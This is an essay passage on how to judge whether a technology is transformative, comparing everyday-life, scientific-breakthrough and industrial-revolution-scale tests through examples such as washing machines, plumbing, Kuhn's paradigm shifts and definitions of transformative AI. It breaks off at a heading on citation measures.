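# What Makes a Technology Transformative: Everyday Life, Scientific Breakthroughs and Forecasts of AI

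## Why "transformative" means different things to different people

A transformative technology brings about a large and lasting change in how people live, what they know or how their society works. Economists, historians of technology and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) all use the phrase, and most of them would apply it to electricity. They disagree about what has to change, and by how much. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) collected four published definitions of "transformative AI" and judged all four ambiguous in some respect.

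The electric washing machine looks enormously important if judged by its effect on everyday life, but trivial if judged by its contribution to science. Inventors had been patenting washing machines in England since 1691, yet in 1900 nearly every American household still used a scrubboard. Small electric motors became cheap in the following decade. Manufacturers then attached them to the hand cranks of the washers and wringers they already knew how to make, as Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* recounts, and by 1941 about 52% of American households owned an electric washer or could use one in their building. Physicists learned nothing from this, because the machine only applied principles of the electric motor that they had worked out in the nineteenth century.

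The washing machine made a large difference to the person doing the laundry, though a physicist listing the great technologies of the century would probably not think of it. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) cites a study from 1945–46 in which a farm wife, Mrs. Verett, took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load before her farm had electricity and 41 minutes afterwards. The distance she walked during the wash fell from 3,181 feet to 332. The comparison overstates the electric washer's effect in one way, since electrification also brought her a dryer and piped hot water, and understates it in another, since her "by hand" method already included a petrol-driven washer. *Markets Are Setting Washerwomen Free*, published by HumanProgress, reports the economist Ha-Joon Chang's view that the washing machine has changed daily life more than the internet has.

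Much of the disagreement arises because people use three different tests. On the everyday-life test, a technology is transformative if it changes how most people live, work, eat, travel, keep healthy and spend their time. On the science test, it is transformative if it overturns accepted science, opens a new field or changes how scientists make discoveries. People who hold this view often borrow Thomas Kuhn's term "paradigm shift", which means the replacement of one shared framework of scientific practice by another. On the scale test, it is transformative if it changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set this standard for AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

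A technology can pass either of the first two tests and fail the other. The table below sorts some technologies by how they changed everyday life and how they changed science, regardless of how much science went into making them.

| | Large change in science | Small change in science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Large change in everyday life** | Vaccines, antibiotics | Washing machine, flush toilet |
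| **Small change in everyday life** | Gravitational-wave detector, radio telescope | Concorde |

Before vaccines and antibiotics, nursing the sick may have been the most time-consuming part of housework. Measles could keep a child in bed for a month, and pneumonia could mean six months of rest. Vaccines and antibiotics also contributed to research. Work on vaccines helped to found immunology, and geneticists still use antibiotic resistance to pick out bacteria that have taken up a new piece of DNA. The flush toilet belongs in the same category as the washing machine because it changed a daily routine and the health of whole cities without changing scientific theory.

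Radio telescopes led astronomers to quasars and pulsars, and gravitational-wave detectors, which first registered a collision of two black holes in 2015, gave them a new way to observe the universe. Neither instrument has changed everyday life. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen of the aircraft entered airline service, and most people never flew on one. The physics of supersonic flight was already old when Concorde first flew.

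Some technologies don't fit the table well. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy, but in most years they have made little difference to most people's daily lives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone account for this by distinguishing breadth, the number of areas of life a technology changes, from extremity, the size of the change. Electricity changed many areas, while nuclear technology brought extreme change to a few.

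The table also leaves out the scale test, which probably no entry would pass alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though clusters of technologies seem to have done so together. Greenwood and colleagues claim that the "household revolution", which covers all the appliances and services that entered the home, had no less impact than the industrial revolution. But their model is about married women's employment and doesn't come close to establishing that claim.

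### Basic economic terms

Invention is making the first working version of a technology. Adoption is a single household's or firm's decision to start using it, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population. Diffusion usually takes longer than people expect, partly because of price. New appliances were expensive at first, and poorer American families tended to buy them years after richer ones, when the price had dropped.

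Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year, and GDP per person divides that value by the population. GDP mostly counts what people sell, so it is poorly suited to judging a technology like the washing machine. Before the electric washer, many American households, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. The new machine put much of that trade out of business and moved the work to housewives. GDP had counted the laundress's wages, but it did not count the housewives' unpaid work. Free digital services raise a similar problem today, according to a chapter by the economists Coyle and Poquiz that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

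Labour productivity and total factor productivity are easy to confuse. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital includes machines, buildings and software. Its growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

Suppose that a commercial laundry keeps its staff's hours fixed, buys 6% more machines of the kind it already has, and washes 3% more clothes. Its labour productivity has risen by 3%. If machines make up a third of the laundry's costs, the extra machines should account for about a third of 6%, or 2 percentage points of the gain. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Perhaps the manager found a better way to schedule the loads. In general, and ignoring changes in the skills of the workforce:

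labour productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked)

National statisticians do the same calculation for a whole economy, adding a term for the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in American private business outside farming rose by 3.0% in 2024. Total factor productivity contributed 1.5 points, additional capital 1.1 and the make-up of the workforce 0.3. Preliminary figures for 2025 show a rise of 2.2%, with contributions of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 points respectively. (Neither set adds up exactly because of rounding.) Lower growth in total factor productivity accounted for nearly all of the slowdown.

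Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it doesn't measure technology directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it also includes efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms. A country could raise its labour productivity for years by buying more equipment, with no growth in total factor productivity.

Small differences in these growth rates add up slowly. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* calculates that if American productivity grew by 2.2% a year instead of 1.5%, GDP per person after a decade would be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. An economist would be delighted with that gain, but it is far too small to pass the scale test.

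### Potential, use and effect

People who argue about whether a technology is transformative are often talking about different stages of its adoption. Its potential is what it could do if people used it widely and well. Its present use is who uses it now, and for what. Its effect so far is the difference it has made compared with a world without it. Its eventual effect is the difference it will have made once it has finished spreading and people have adapted their lives to it.

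Mrs. Verett's 41 minutes are a measure of the washing machine's potential, and the 52% of households with access in 1941 are a measure of its use. The machine took away the drudgery of laundry but did not reduce the hours spent on it. American housewives spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. They had taken over work that laundresses once did, and standards had risen as well. Families changed their sheets and underwear more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times the weight of laundry that her mother had.

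Even the figures for hours of housework are in dispute. Greenwood and colleagues report that the average household's housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) reports that women of working age cut their hours by only about six a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men added thirteen between 1900 and 2005. Some of the gap comes from definitions. Greenwood's figures cover only cooking, laundry and cleaning, whereas Ramey's "home production" also includes shopping, looking after family members and managing the household, as NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) explains. But Ramey's estimates draw on thousands of time diaries, and they are more consistent with the older time studies, in which the housewife's week hardly changes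 for half a century. It seems safer to say that appliances made housework lighter than that they eliminated most of it.

The eventual effect is even harder to determine. The share of married American women in the workforce rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. In the main version of Greenwood and colleagues' model, household technology alone accounts for 28 of the 51 percentage points by which women's employment rises over the century. Invention & Technology presents the opposing view, that most women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made it bearable to combine paid work with housework but did not cause women to do so. Both accounts were written decades after the washing machine came into common use, but they still disagree about its effect because nobody can observe the twentieth century without it.

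Published definitions of transformative AI differ on whether AI becomes transformative when it gains certain abilities or when it has certain effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels of transformative AI by potential because, they argue, nobody can be certain in advance what a given system will do to society. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also uses a definition based on ability: AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses a definition based on effect. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If that average is the 0.9% a year that American business recorded between 1987 and 2025,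 the threshold is roughly 2.7% to 4.5% a year. A system sitting unused in a laboratory could meet a definition based on ability but not this one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when society starts to change. In its example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

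### Why the word matters

The three tests apply whether or not a change is welcome. The washing machine made housework easier but put laundresses out of work. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* conveys the size of the industrial revolution by comparing it with the Black Death and the two world wars, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chart the same revolution using output and the capacity to make war. Although advertisers have made "transformative" sound like praise, someone who expects AI to be a disaster can use the word as readily as someone who expects AI to cure cancer.

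The choice of meaning affects where people direct money and attention. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, built its AI programme around Karnofsky's definition. Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered the definition mistook it for the familiar talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. A researcher who made that mistake could easily send the funder a proposal that was sensible but addressed the wrong subject.

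Governments face the same difficulty. In 2018 the White House announced that AI was "quickly transforming American life". That is a claim about everyday life, and it calls for quite different policies from a claim about a second industrial revolution. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie different policies to different stages. They say safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it, while labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear.

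The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

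## The view that everyday life is the test

The researchers in that survey were forecasting what machines would be able to do. The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen and the historian David Edgerton start instead with what ordinary people do all day and the tools they use. Gordon and Cowen wanted to show that American progress had slowed, and Edgerton thought that historians paid too much attention to inventors. Although none of them set out to define "transformative", their arguments make the best case for the everyday-life test.

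### Plumbing, kitchens and paper-clips

Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, describes a choice he liked to give lecture audiences. Under option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that can reach Amazon, but lose everything invented since. Under option B, they keep every invention up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but have to carry water in and waste out, and walk to an outhouse at three on a rainy morning. Audiences usually laughed because A was so obviously better.

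Gordon's description of American life in 1870 helps explain the laughter. Candles and oil lamps left houses dark and smoky. Bedrooms had no heating, so people took warm bricks to bed. The average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. In *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon adds that some people found heating bathwater such a nuisance that they bathed once a month. He argues that many improvements could happen only once. For example, passenger travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a Boeing 707 by 1958 and, apart from Concorde, has become no faster since.

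The choice can't show that plumbing matters more than computing. It compares one of the great inventions of the nineteenth century with the gadgets of a single decade, and people who choose A keep email, web search and ordinary mobile phones.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, doubted that A was the obvious choice. *The Post-Productive Economy*, published on The Technium, describes farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, who had built three-storey houses with no running water and no toilet, not even an outhouse, but who had mobile phones and social media accounts. Gordon replied that phones are cheap, that a toilet is useless until somebody lays pipes and sewers, and that ordinary mobile phones already existed in 2002. He is right about the pipes, but an outhouse needs no sewer, and the farmers could have afforded one.

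Cowen compares his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who was born in 1905 and by the middle of her life had seen the coming of electricity, the flush toilet, the car, radio and television. Cowen was born in 1962 and thinks that not much has changed in his own life apart from computers and the internet. He made the point in his kitchen for Solman's *The Great Stagnation*, a 2011 television report that shares its title with Cowen's book. He said that the electricity, sink, cabinets, oven and stove were all common by the 1930s. When Solman objected that the microwave was not, Cowen said that he hardly used his. In a passage of the book quoted in the newsletter Roots of Progress, Cowen says that material life, leaving out the "seemingly magical internet", "isn't so different from what it was in 1953". Kling's *Growth, like the future, is not evenly distributed* quotes another economist,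 Larry Summers, who says that his grandmother would have been lost if she had been returned to her girlhood home, whereas he would miss relatively little in his own childhood home.

This argument is easier to make about kitchens than about communication. Gordon himself says that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communications and information technology, and the way people kept in touch with relatives abroad changed greatly between 1953 and 2011. He treats these areas as narrow because Americans spent only about 7% of GDP on them in 2014. But how much a family spends on something is a poor guide to how much of the day it takes up, especially when much of it is free.

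The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection in Bet On It's *Existence, Enhancement, CPI Bias, and Progress*. He argues that an invention is worth little when it first appears and gains most of its value from later improvement. The first petrol cars were toys for millionaires. Thirty years after the Wright brothers flew, most long-distance travellers still took trains and ships. If Caplan is right, Cowen's bigger fridge with an ice-maker is part of the same slow improvement that made fridges worth having. Cowen answers that earlier decades also had plenty of unmeasured improvements, which seems fair. Caplan's examples count against dating progress by inventions, but not against judging it by everyday life.

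In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) bases a whole history on a similar point about dates, that a technology is typically in greatest use decades after its invention. The world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1900 or 1950, and since the late 1960s factories have made many more bicycles each year than cars. He asks in earnest whether the condom is more significant in history than the aeroplane. He still thinks new things matter, and says in strategy+business' *Technology and Its Discontents* that he wants to celebrate rapid change and is hostile only to "pseudo-change" and "the cult of future change".

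But Edgerton does not think that wide use is enough to make a technology significant. Paper-clips are everywhere, but if they vanished people would use staples, pins or folders and barely notice. He borrows a rule from economic historians, who measure the significance of a technology by how much better it is than the best alternative. Robert Fogel applied the rule to American railways by comparing them with canals and horse-drawn wagons. By Fogel's rough calculation, railways raised output in 1890 by less than 5% of GDP. Without them, the American economy would have reached its 1890 output a year or two later.

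Judging a technology's importance means comparing the present with a world that never had it, but people often imagine suddenly losing it instead. Edgerton cites a newspaper article that imagined the world without computers and concluded that it would barely function, which is what would happen if every existing computer stopped tomorrow. A world that had never had electronic computers would have kept its punched-card machines, slide rules and rooms full of clerks with calculators, and would presumably have gone on improving them.

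Gordon partly makes the same mistake. He uses Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, to show how much people depend on the older inventions. New Yorkers lost their lifts, subway, lighting and refrigeration, and many lost heat and running water. But they lived in tall buildings that were practical only with lifts and pumps. A city that had never had piped water would have had public baths, water carriers and commercial laundries. Plumbing still easily passes Edgerton's test, because nineteenth-century cities had these alternatives and suffered from typhoid anyway. The iPad does much worse, because a laptop or phone could already do most of what it did in 2010.

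### Five ways to measure a change in daily life

The simplest measure is the share of households that have a device or a connection. No American home had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940, according to Gordon, nearly all urban homes had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet, 58% had central heating and 56% had a refrigerator. These figures are easy to collect and difficult to dispute. They show how fast a technology spread but not how much difference it made, since something as minor as the paper clip would be in an even larger share of homes.

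Time-use diaries capture daily life better than ownership figures do. People write down what they did through a day, and researchers add up the hours for each activity. The totals can show that a family watches television for three hours an evening, not just that it owns a set. But the diaries don't distinguish an hour of scrubbing from an hour of watching a machine scrub, which matters a good deal for housework.

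Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses life expectancy at birth to measure health because it reflects hunger, infection, violence and accidents, as well as the success of efforts to prevent them. He estimates that the world average changed by perhaps five years over all of pre-industrial history. By 2000, it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Gordon reports that life expectancy in the United States rose from 45 to 72 between 1870 and 1970.

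The timing of the rise in American life expectancy supports Gordon's emphasis on plumbing. Life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, and antibiotics arrived only near the end of the first half. Gordon gives much of the credit to running water, water treatment and the refrigeration of milk and meat. But the difference in rates alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed, or separate their effects from those of food laws. It also doesn't show what people did with the extra years.

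The fourth measure is the price of a service rather than of the device that provides it. Light is a good subject because people still want the same thing from a lamp, even though lamps have changed completely. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) estimated the efficiency of each kind of lighting back to Babylonian times and used the estimates to build what he called a "true" price index. He then compared it with a conventional index, which tracks the prices of the things people buy to make light.

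*The Trouble with GDP* (2017) explains that, by the conventional method, the price of light rose by a factor of three to five between 1800 and 1992. But the price in cents per lumen-hour (one lumen, a unit of light output, for one hour) fell more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus concluded that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Economists subtract price growth from spending growth to estimate how much more people are getting, so overstating the growth in the price of light understates the growth in living standards.

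Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives some of Nordhaus's underlying figures. A whale-oil lamp produced about 0.13 lumens per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6 and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. In 1800 a person had to work for about five hours, or half a day, to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern 60-watt incandescent bulb, at 860 lumens, produces in 70 minutes.

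Nordhaus's index is very good at measuring the gradual improvement that Caplan cares about, but less good at measuring how much life changed. When the cost of an evening's light falls from five hours' work to five minutes', people can read and sew after dark. When it falls from two seconds' work to one, the index still falls by half, but people's evenings don't change.

The last measure is what people would need to be paid to give a product up. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the benefit a person gets from a product beyond its price. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure it for digital products in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*. In the experiments with real payments, participants chose between keeping a product and being paid to go without it for a set period, and they received the money only if they went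 without. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much would mean missing a payment worth having, and asking for too little would mean losing the product for less than it was worth to them. The median user needed about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

Suppose five people would need to be paid at least $5, $20, $48, $100 and $400, respectively, to give up Facebook for a month. The median is $48, as in the study. Their total benefit is the sum of the five amounts, $573 a month, or about $115 each. Multiplying the median by five gives only $240. The median describes a typical user, but an estimate of the total based on it can be far too low when a few people value the service very highly.

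None of the $573 appears in GDP, because Facebook charges its users nothing. If it charged $10 a month, the user who values it at $5 would leave, and each of the other four would ask for $10 less to give it up, because they would also save the fee. The typical user's benefit comes to $576 a year if every month is worth the same. That assumption is doubtful because a month away from Facebook could be a pleasant break, while a year away could mean losing touch with people.

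Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni reported in an earlier version of the study that the choice experiments showed "convergent validity", meaning that different ways of measuring the same thing gave similar answers. The amounts still depend on circumstances. A rich user can hold out for more than a poor one, and all five people might ask for less if their friends were leaving too. Gordon's question about the outhouse is an informal version of the same experiment, in which no money is offered and nobody has to live with their choice.

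### What happened to housework

Housework should be the strongest case for the everyday-life test. Gordon writes that the connected house and its appliances freed women from long hours of laundry, sewing and baking, which helped them take paid jobs. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan was much less optimistic in *More Work for Mother* (1983), and Ramey's estimates mostly support her.

Ramey found that two-thirds of the fall in women's housework came after 1965, when most of the famous appliances had already arrived. By Gordon's own account, Americans had nearly every major appliance except the microwave by 1970, so new machines can't easily explain the later fall. Women were taking paid jobs and men were doing more at home. Ramey also found that the average time spent on housework and family care across the whole population rose slightly over the century.

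Cowan's explanation is that much of the new technology replaced the housewife's helpers. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, which saved her husband and sons a lot of chopping, but she still had to cook. Factory-milled flour spared the men the trip to the mill, but white flour encouraged her to bake yeast bread and cakes, which took longer than cornbread. Servants became rarer. Later, when grocers stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls, a woman with a car did the driving they had once done for her.

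Standards of cleanliness also rose, and not only for laundry. Once people had learned that germs cause disease, a dirty kitchen seemed dangerous as well as embarrassing. The housewife of the 1960s got far more cleaning done per hour than her grandmother had, but she spent no less time on housework.

The kitchen tap changed everyday life more than the time it saved would suggest. At two miles an hour with full buckets, the North Carolina housewife's 148 miles would take her 74 hours a year, or less than an hour and a half a week, not counting the time spent drawing and heating the water. A time-use diary would therefore show a rather small saving. But she had been carrying 35 tons of water a year, or about 190 pounds a day, and after the tap arrived she did not have to carry any.

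Household technology before 1965 therefore barely passes the everyday-life test if the measure is hours of housework, but passes easily if it is physical effort, cleanliness and health. The evidence counts against the popular story that appliances gave women their time back, and against Gordon where he relies on it. It weakens his argument about running water much less.

### Objections and replies

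Nuclear weapons are the most awkward case for this view because they changed war and diplomacy but few people's daily routines. thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who counts them among the most important inventions of all time. Silver admits that their effect on daily life isn't obvious to people protected by a superpower's arsenal, though someone in Ukraine might disagree. He ranks them so high because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity.

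Edgerton runs into the same difficulty. He is scathing about the first atomic bombs, which did about as much damage as large conventional air raids at enormously greater cost. But when he discusses the post-war American nuclear arsenal, which was too powerful to use, he says that "we have to throw away our use criterion".

One possible reply is that the nuclear arsenal did affect everyday life, through taxes. The United States spent nearly $6 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices, or roughly $500 a year for each American. But people can pay for something without living differently because of it. Another possible reply is that the risk of nuclear war should count, since such a war would certainly change everyday life. But then any technology with a small chance of causing a catastrophe would pass the test, even if it had not yet changed everyday life.

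It seems better to concede that the everyday-life test identifies one kind of importance and that nuclear weapons have another. But someone who concedes this can no longer use the test to rank everything that matters in history.

Critics can also point out that nearly everyone may adopt a technology and go on living much as before. Flat screens replaced bulky televisions in most living rooms, but people kept watching television in much the same way. Edgerton's rule answers this objection well enough, because it measures how much better the new technology is than what people would otherwise have used. Surveys of how many people use AI have the same limit, since they don't show how much it has changed people's lives.

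Agriculture is a harder example. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, finds no clear benefit to the average person from the move to farming that began around 10,000 BCE. Child mortality seems to have stayed about the same and people did not grow taller, while formal hierarchy and slavery probably became more common. He stresses that the evidence is thin. If he is right, one of the largest changes ever in how people live would barely show up in two of the usual measures of health. But the everyday-life test is about whether life changed, and measures of welfare are the wrong way to detect that. A family that stopped moving from camp to camp and started ploughing plainly changed its life.

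Another worry is that people stop noticing what they are used to. Gordon agrees that we forget how recent our comforts are, and admits he never put his choice to a roomful of 15-year-olds, who he thinks could imagine neither a world without Facebook nor one without bathrooms. This is a good reason not to rely on asking people what has changed their lives. Diaries and records of household equipment avoid the problem, but payment experiments avoid only part of it. They make people consider going without a product, but someone who has built a routine around it will ask for more money to do so than someone who never had it, and some of the extra money is compensation for breaking a habit.

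Perhaps the most serious complaint is that the test works only in hindsight. In 1900 Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles, and anyone applying the test would have dismissed the car. Thirty years later they had 26.8 million. Thomas Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, and by the economist Paul David's count, electricity took almost four decades to produce a surge in factory productivity. Brynjolfsson made this objection to Cowen in Solman's report. He said that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then level off, and that Cowen was looking at the ones that had already levelled off. Kelly suggested that the full effect of computer networks might take another 80 years to appear.

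Defenders can answer that early judgements have a bad record. Edgerton quotes an analyst who predicted in 1948 that atomic energy and supersonic flight would bring a "staggering" fourth industrial revolution. Gordon lists errors in the other direction, including an 1876 Western Union memo that rejected the telephone as a serious means of communication. Waiting to see how everyday life changes protects against both kinds of error, but it is little help to anyone who has to decide now.

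They can do a little better than wait, because technologies reach some households long before others. American cities had most modern conveniences by 1929, while small towns and farms got them later. A farmer's wife in 1930 could learn a good deal about how electricity and piped water would change her day by staying with a cousin in the city. This works only if somebody has already found a technology's best uses and is using it to the full.

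## The view that scientific breakthroughs are the test

Scientists can often tell that a discovery has changed their subject long before it changes everyday life. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. By the time they won a Nobel Prize for it in 1962, it had remade much of biology but done very little for patients. Anyone judging by its effect on science could have called the discovery transformative before it changed everyday life, because it had already opened a new field.

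### Kuhn's scientific revolutions

Thomas Kuhn trained as a physicist and became a historian of science. His book *The structure of scientific revolutions* (Kuhn, 1996), first published in 1962, describes long periods of routine work interrupted by occasional upheavals.

In the routine periods, the scientists in a field share a paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies them with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn called solving these puzzles "normal science". Scientists expect the puzzles to have solutions, as people do with crosswords, and a scientist who can't solve one usually blames themselves rather than the puzzle.

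Nineteenth-century astronomers, for example, worked within Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. The discovery was normal science in Kuhn's terms, even though it was one of the great scientific achievements of the century.

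Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from Newtonian predictions. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody could find it. Kuhn calls a puzzle that scientists have failed to solve with the paradigm's tools an anomaly. One anomaly seldom shakes a paradigm, and astronomers knew about Mercury's for more than fifty years without giving up on Newton. A crisis begins when scientists lose confidence that their paradigm can deal with its most troubling anomalies. They argue about fundamentals and take up ideas they would once have dismissed. If a rival paradigm then replaces the old one, Kuhn calls the change a scientific revolution.

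Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's theory in this way. The revolution began with Einstein's attempt to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of relativity, not with Mercury's orbit. In 1915 he showed that the new theory predicted that orbit correctly with no extra planet. The theory also changed what physicists thought gravity was, from a force acting across empty space to the curvature of space and time. Physicists then went back to normal science with a new set of puzzles.

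Kuhn also claimed that science under one paradigm is "incommensurable" with science under another, meaning roughly that the two have no common measure. That claim was always controversial, but the science test doesn't depend on it. Kuhn eventually moved from a picture of science as a series of revolutions to a more evolutionary one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*.

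Le Verrier, who predicted the existence of Neptune, and Einstein both solved a famous problem about a planet's orbit, but only Einstein changed the paradigm. The difficulty of a problem doesn't determine whether its solution changes the paradigm. A proof of a famous conjecture, whether a person or an AI system finds it, is usually like the discovery of Neptune, because it shows that the conjecture follows from axioms mathematicians already accept. But if the proof contains a method that opens a new field, that method makes it pass the science test.

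Most breakthroughs seem to be like Le Verrier's. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, quote earlier research which found that most answered an existing question and fitted the current literature. If only paradigm shifts counted, most of the discoveries that scientists celebrate would fail the science test. Counting new fields and new methods as well is more sensible.

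### How a funding agency defined "transformative"

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, had a practical reason to define "transformative". According to *The Promise and Perils of Transformative Research*, the agency seems to have started using the term at a workshop in Santa Fe in September 2004. The organisers called themselves the Task Group on High-Risk Research, and "transformative" was largely a new name for "high-risk".

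*Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007), a report by the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, defines transformative research as research driven by ideas with "the potential to radically change our understanding" of an important scientific or engineering concept, or research that leads to a new paradigm or field. The Board contrasted this with the step-by-step work that makes up most of science, but called the two equally valuable. It worried that reviewers with a stake in current ideas would reject proposals that challenged them, and that scientists had stopped submitting such proposals as a result. The agency's programmes could spend up to 5% of their funds on small exploratory grants without the usual review, but in 2004 they spent only 0.5%.

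NSF adopted slightly different wording. Its definition covers "ideas, discoveries, or tools", so a new instrument can qualify, and it extends to education. It also leaves out the word "potential". Read literally, it requires research to have already changed our understanding, so nobody can know whether a project qualifies when deciding whether to fund it.

The Board acknowledged that most examples of transformative research become recognisable only long after the work is finished. Geologists accepted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift only after decades of further research. The Board also told the story of Charles Townes, who spent two years at Columbia University trying to build a device that would produce an intense beam of microwaves. Two Nobel laureates from his department told him that it would never work and that he was wasting money. Townes, who had tenure, carried on. The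 device, called the maser, worked about two months later, in April 1954, and led to the laser.

Townes was stubborn, but his maser is a poor example of a paradigm shift because it relied on stimulated emission, which Einstein had described in 1917, and left quantum physics unchanged. The two laureates were wrong about what somebody could build. The maser passes the science test because it opened a field and gave scientists a new tool, which fits NSF's wording better than the Board's account of overthrown orthodoxies.

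### Being a breakthrough, resting on one and making more

People who call a technology a scientific breakthrough may mean that building it was itself a discovery, that it depends on an earlier discovery, or that scientists use it to make further discoveries.

Building a technology is rarely a scientific discovery in itself. The maser was an exception, and so was the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team ran under the stands of a Chicago sports field in 1942, which showed that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself. Engineers who build the thousandth reactor may greatly improve the design without teaching physicists anything new.

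Nearly every modern technology depends on an earlier discovery. The motors in washing machines and electric toothbrushes both go back to Michael Faraday's demonstration in 1821 that an electric current could keep a wire circling a magnet. If depending on such a discovery were enough to make a technology transformative, nearly every electrical appliance would qualify, so it makes more sense to credit Faraday than the appliances.

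The strongest version of the science test concerns research tools such as the microscope. Dutch spectacle-makers, or people who knew their craft, made the first ones around 1600 without any new theory of light. In the 1670s Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, used home-made lenses to see bacteria, which nobody had known to exist. Biologists later used better microscopes to work out that living things consist of cells and that particular microbes cause particular diseases. Modern biology depends on the microscope, although most people have never owned one.

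The best-known name for this idea comes from a 1957 paper by the economist Zvi Griliches, who described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. He meant that breeders had found a procedure they could keep using to produce new kinds of corn. They inbred separate lines of maize for several generations and then crossed them, which produced vigorous seed. No single hybrid grew well everywhere, so they had to repeat the process for each region. Farmers in Iowa were planting hybrids widely by about 1940, while those in Alabama had to wait for varieties that suited the South.

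In 2018 the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the phrase to AI. They thought that industrial robots would mostly do existing jobs more cheaply. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, seemed different to them because researchers in many sciences could use it to find patterns and make predictions. They pointed to the growing number of papers and patents since about 2009 that used learning methods outside computer science. Theirs was an early version of the argument that AI-driven research could become a source of economy-wide growth.

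A method of invention might matter more than an ordinary invention. A single discovery adds one item to what scientists know, but a tool that lets a field make 22 discoveries a year instead of 20 adds 20 in a decade, and some of those may be tools themselves. This comparison holds only if the extra discoveries are as good as the rest, because a tool that only helped scientists publish more papers would produce the same figures.

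Deciding which tools to count is also hard, since scientists could not do much without glass, paper or electric light. Edgerton's rule of comparing a technology with the best alternative helps here too. By that rule, microscopes matter more to biology than word processors, because biologists could have kept using typewriters and lost some time, but they had no other way to see bacteria.

### Measuring breakthroughs by citations

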